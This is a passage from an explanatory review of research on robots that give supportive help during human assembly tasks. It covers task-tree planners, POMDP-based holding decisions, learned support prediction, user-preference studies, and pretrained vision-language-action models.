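Researchers have also tried to learn a particular person's preferences from demonstrations. In 2018, Grigore and colleagues proposed a model that predicts supportive actions from demonstrated movements and a person's hidden preferences. According to the 2022 version of *How to be Helpful?*, they did not evaluate it in a full human-robot system.

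The two routes could work together. Hayes wrote in the 2015 summary that demonstrations could shape and specialise each kind of support. A demonstrated action could give the planner a good candidate that it might never have found by itself. The planner could then help decide when to generalise the action by simulating it in a new situation before the robot tries it. But it would evaluate the action only against the ways of working already available to it, so if those are all right-handed, the left-handed builder would still have to reach across the chair.

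## What later tests with people and robots showed

Hayes and Scassellati tested their supportive planner only in simulation, so they did not show whether a real builder would finish sooner or welcome the help. Other researchers, some in the same Yale lab, have since studied both questions.

### Building a table with a nearly blind robot

Olivier Mangin, Alessandro Roncone and Scassellati gave their robot a task tree like Hayes's, but wrote it by hand instead of learning it from demonstrations. They added an "alternative" operator to Hayes's ordered and unordered groups, for cases where the builder needs only one of several branches, such as fixing a leg with either screws or glue.

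They had introduced this operator in a 2017 system in which a robot and a person negotiated who would do each subtask, which resembles Hayes's description of planning as role assignment. According to the preprint of *How to be Helpful?*, that technique had a statistically significant effect on completion time, and participants generally preferred the system. In the new system, the person did all the assembly and the robot only helped, as in Hayes's leader-assistant arrangement.

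The robot could wait, hold a part, bring an object or clear one away. It used cameras to pick things up, but it could not see how far the job had progressed. After each action, it received an error signal if its own sensors detected a problem, such as an empty gripper, or if the builder pressed a button. Otherwise it received no signal. While waiting, it asked the builder to say when the step was finished.

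Software converted each subtask at the bottom of the tree into a small POMDP. The hidden state consists of the current subtask, the objects on the table and whether the builder likes to have parts held. The tree then links the small models. If one step must follow another, finishing the first leads to the second with certainty. If there are two alternatives, the robot starts with a 50% belief in each. The robot plans only a short way ahead, using these rewards:

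| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The table is complete | 100 |
| A subtask is complete | 10 |
| The robot holds a part for a builder who wants this | 10 |
| A tool or part is missing when a subtask ends | −15 |
| An object is still in the workspace at the end | −15 |
| The robot holds a part | −2 |
| The robot fetches or clears an object | −1 |
| The robot waits | 0 |

Holding loses the robot 2 points but gains it an extra 10 if the builder wants it. If the robot thinks the probability of that is p, holding gains points on average when 10p > 2, which means p is above 20%. An early attempt is worth even more, because the robot can use the builder's reaction to decide what to do for the remaining legs.

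The robot stores its belief as a large set of guesses about the hidden state, and it discards guesses that do not fit what happens. If it holds a leg and nobody objects, it discards most of the guesses in which the builder dislikes having parts held. In one trial, the robot's belief that the builder wanted parts held was 41% at the first hold, 86% at the second and 97% when it fetched the next leg. In another, the belief was 35% just before the robot tried to hold a part. When the builder pressed the button, the belief fell to 3%, and the robot did not try again.

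These trials used Baxter, a two-armed research robot, and a miniature table with 16 screws. The table's design came from *The HRC Model Set for Human-Robot Collaboration Research* (2017), which describes a set of quarter-size furniture that most research robots can lift. Four people each built the table twice. In one condition, the robot could give every kind of help it offered. In the other, the experimenters told participants to prefer the robot not to hold parts, and to press the button if it tried. The robot had no information about this instruction.

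When the robot's support included holding, building the table took an average of 649 seconds and the robot performed 21 actions. Without holding, it took 747 seconds and the robot performed 14 actions. The researchers reported that adding holding reduced completion time by 13.2% on average.

That figure measures only the value of holding, because the robot fetched and cleared objects in both conditions and nobody built the table alone. The participants were also told to dislike holding, so the trials show that the robot can respond to an objection, but not that people's real preferences are as stable or as easy to express as instructed ones. The researchers called the live evaluation qualitative in the preprint.

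They also ran 6,000 simulated interactions on a single leg-assembly step, with builders who ranged from never wanting the robot to hold for them to always wanting it to. In most cases the adaptive robot scored higher than both a robot that always held and one that never did. But the simulated builders followed the same model that the robot used for planning, which made the task easier than it would be with real people.

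The 2022 version of *How to be Helpful?* raised a more basic problem, that the rewards may not match what the help is worth to the person. The researchers suggested basing some rewards on measured times. The reward for bringing a tool could be the time the person would need to fetch it, and the reward for respecting a preference could be the time people would give up to have it respected.

They also argued that a helper needs only a partial model of the task. Their robot did not know how to drive a screw, but it could ask the builder whether a step was finished, or move on when the step was likely enough to be finished. The trials support this argument for the details within a step, but they do not show that a robot could cope with missing steps, because Baxter had the complete plan of eight subtasks.

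### Predicting the right help without a tree

A robot may be able to choose the right kind of help without the tree. In *Predicting Supportive Behaviors for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Grigore, Mangin and colleagues (2018) designed a system to learn from motion-capture recordings of people at work, plus a few recordings labelled with the right support for each step, but they tested it on simulated data. A tree in Hayes and Scassellati's style generated valid ways of assembling a chair, and each step produced five noisy yes-or-no features. The system received the features but not the tree.

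From 500 unlabelled sequences, the system learned a hidden Markov model whose states stand for what the person might be doing. It then used between 3 and 20 labelled sequences to estimate which support belongs with each state:

P(support u | state k) = weight of state k at moments labelled u ÷ total weight of state k

Each moment's weight is the probability that the person was in state k at that moment. For example, if the weights for state 4 add up to 10 across the labelled sequences, and 9 of that comes from moments labelled "hold", the robot should hold with 90% probability.

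On a 12-step task, the system chose the right support about 83% of the time, making two errors on average and one at best. Grigore and colleagues also trained it on a task with two main parts and tested it with the parts in the opposite order. The best-performing model made as few as four errors, only one more than when they trained and tested it on the same task.

This is good evidence that a robot can learn some of what the tree contains without storing it as a tree. But in the simulation, each step always produced its features with the same probabilities, and real people are less consistent. The same researchers addressed individual preferences in a separate paper, *Preference-Based Assistance Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration Tasks* (2018).

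### Help that people like but that takes longer

The Yale table trials measured help mainly by completion time. In *Supportive Actions for Manipulation in Human-Robot Coworker Teams* (2020), Bansal, Newbury and colleagues found that people may prefer a robot that takes longer. They did not build on Hayes's work and defined a supportive action more narrowly, as one that reduces future interference with a coworker but is not necessary for the robot's own task. For example, when two people reset a chessboard, the one with the black pieces might push some white pieces towards the other player so that their arms do not cross later.

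Their robot therefore had its own job. It had to bring red blocks to its side of a table while a person brought yellow blocks to the other side. In the supportive mode, it sometimes moved a yellow block closer to the person first. In the hard layout, more of the blocks were where both partners would reach into the same space. Bansal and colleagues first simulated each combination ten times and counted how often the robot had to stop to avoid a collision:

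| Layout | Robot's behaviour | Task time | Safety stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Own task only | 15.5 s | 4.6 |
| Easy | Supportive | 17.8 s | 3.0 |
| Hard | Own task only | 15.9 s | 7.3 |
| Hard | Supportive | 18.6 s | 2.4 |

They then recruited 18 people to work with a real robot arm and analysed the results of 16. Each person worked with both versions of the robot in both layouts. The supportive robot took an average of 209 seconds to finish, 28% longer than the other version's 163. It made significantly fewer safety stops, but only in the hard layout. People did not finish their own blocks significantly faster with it, and they spent a larger share of their time waiting.

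Even so, participants rated the supportive robot as the better coworker in the hard layout. They had no preference in the easy one, which suggests that they cared whether the help suited the situation. But the hard layout always came second, so experience with the robots may explain part of the difference.

Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, found a similar trade-off. They asked 18 people to build a seven-layer coloured tower from memory, alone, with a mobile robot that helped on request, or with one that brought bricks and pointed out errors unprompted. The job took longer with the robot's help, but 67% of participants preferred the proactive version and 78% judged it the most useful. A planner that scored help only by the time it saves would not have offered it in either study.

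### Following the person's actions without modelling the person

Two 2025 papers from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories and the University of Padua keep the task tree but use very little information about the person. *E-UHTP* (Giacomuzzo, Pegoraro and colleagues) and *Hierarchical Task Planning for Human-Robot Collaborative Assembly* (Pegoraro, Giacomuzzo and colleagues) describe the same planner, which extends a 2023 system called User-aware Hierarchical Task Planning. The planner's hierarchical task network has the same two kinds of group as Hayes's trees, but the robot does part of the assembly itself.

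The robot watches what the person does, removes completed steps from the tree and estimates how long the rest will take. For an ordered group, it adds up the times of the steps. For an unordered group, it averages the time needed if the partners overlap their work as much as possible and the time needed if they do everything in sequence. If a person needs 10 seconds for one step and the robot needs 6 for another, those times are 10 and 16 seconds, so the estimate is 13. The robot repeats this calculation for each of its available steps and chooses the one that leaves the shortest estimated time remaining.

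Giacomuzzo and colleagues write that the 2023 system does not rely on "explicit human models", which is true in that the robot does not estimate the person's goals or beliefs. But for every step that either partner could do, the planner needs the probability that the person will do it. These probabilities are a small model of the person, and somebody has to supply them or learn them from earlier runs.

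The 2025 version adds joint actions, which both partners must do together. Only the person can start one. If the robot is free, it joins in immediately; otherwise it finishes its current step first. The planner can now also recover from a failed step by temporarily replacing it with a recovery step, such as picking up a dropped part, and then putting the original step back in the tree. The planner depends on a separate monitoring system to recognise every action and failure, and a suitable recovery step must already exist.

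All of the tests were simulations. On a chair with five steps, the planner completed every run even when each step had a 50% chance of failing, although the average time rose from 27 seconds at a 10% failure rate to 46 seconds. Pegoraro and colleagues also compared it with a greedy robot, which always takes its quickest available step, and a robot that chooses at random:

| Task | E-UHTP | Greedy | Random |
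|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 22.2 s | 22.5 s | 23.0 s |
| 16 actions | 172.3 s | 178.8 s | 187.4 s |
| 32 actions | 331.1 s | 340.7 s | 344.3 s |

The new planner was fastest each time, but it took only 2% to 4% less time than the greedy robot. The simulated person chose actions at random and had no habits to learn, so the tests could not show whether a better model of the person would have helped.

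Learning a person's habits can make a robot more helpful. Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023) had a robot learn each person's preferences from a short task, use them to predict the person's actions in a different assembly, and update them when its predictions were wrong. In a user study, people spent significantly less time idle with this robot than with one that only reacted.

### Large pretrained models

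Some 2026 systems have no explicit task tree. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In one task, a person attaches the seat and back of a miniature chair in either order, while the robot hands over the right screwdriver and bolts. They trained the model on 100 demonstrations, in which a second person controlled the robot remotely.

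The model π0.5, already trained on general robot manipulation, completed all ten of its chair trials at normal speed, averaging 0.1 mistakes per trial. A model without that earlier training completed only half of its trials, all in the same order, although the demonstrations included both orders equally. So demonstrations alone did not reliably teach the flexibility that a clique records explicitly, but the pretrained model learned it.

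The pretrained model sometimes offered an object before the person was ready, because it predicts movements in short blocks. A block of 16 movements at ten per second covers 1.6 seconds, so if someone in a demonstration holds out a hand one second after the camera image, the model learns to associate an image of a person still working with the start of a handover. Xu and colleagues added a correction that steers the robot away from these false starts. In a study with 16 people assembling a radio, the corrected robot worked faster and failed less often than a more cautious version that replanned at shorter intervals. Xu and colleagues did not compare the corrected robot with one that used a task tree.

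Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes*, used no task-specific training. A pretrained vision-language model compared pictures of a table before and after a person's action, then chose whether the robot should move something or wait. In 120 trials, the robot completed sums with numbered blocks, sorted fruit and vegetables, and put a potato on a cutting board when someone brought out a peeler. It did about as well as versions that received instructions from the user. These tasks suit the method because general knowledge is enough to identify one sensible next move. Assembly leaves less room for error, and *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) reports "critical limitations" when such models direct assembly help without extra checks. It adds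 corrections for the meaning of a plan and its physical execution.

Both new approaches also depend on what the cameras show. Xu and colleagues assume the current view is enough to determine what the person needs, and Liu and colleagues' model uses only the situation before and after the latest action. If a chair looks the same with loose bolts as with tight ones, neither robot could tell from the images alone whether to keep holding it. A robot that tracks the builder's progress through a task tree could tell if it had detected the tightening or asked about it.
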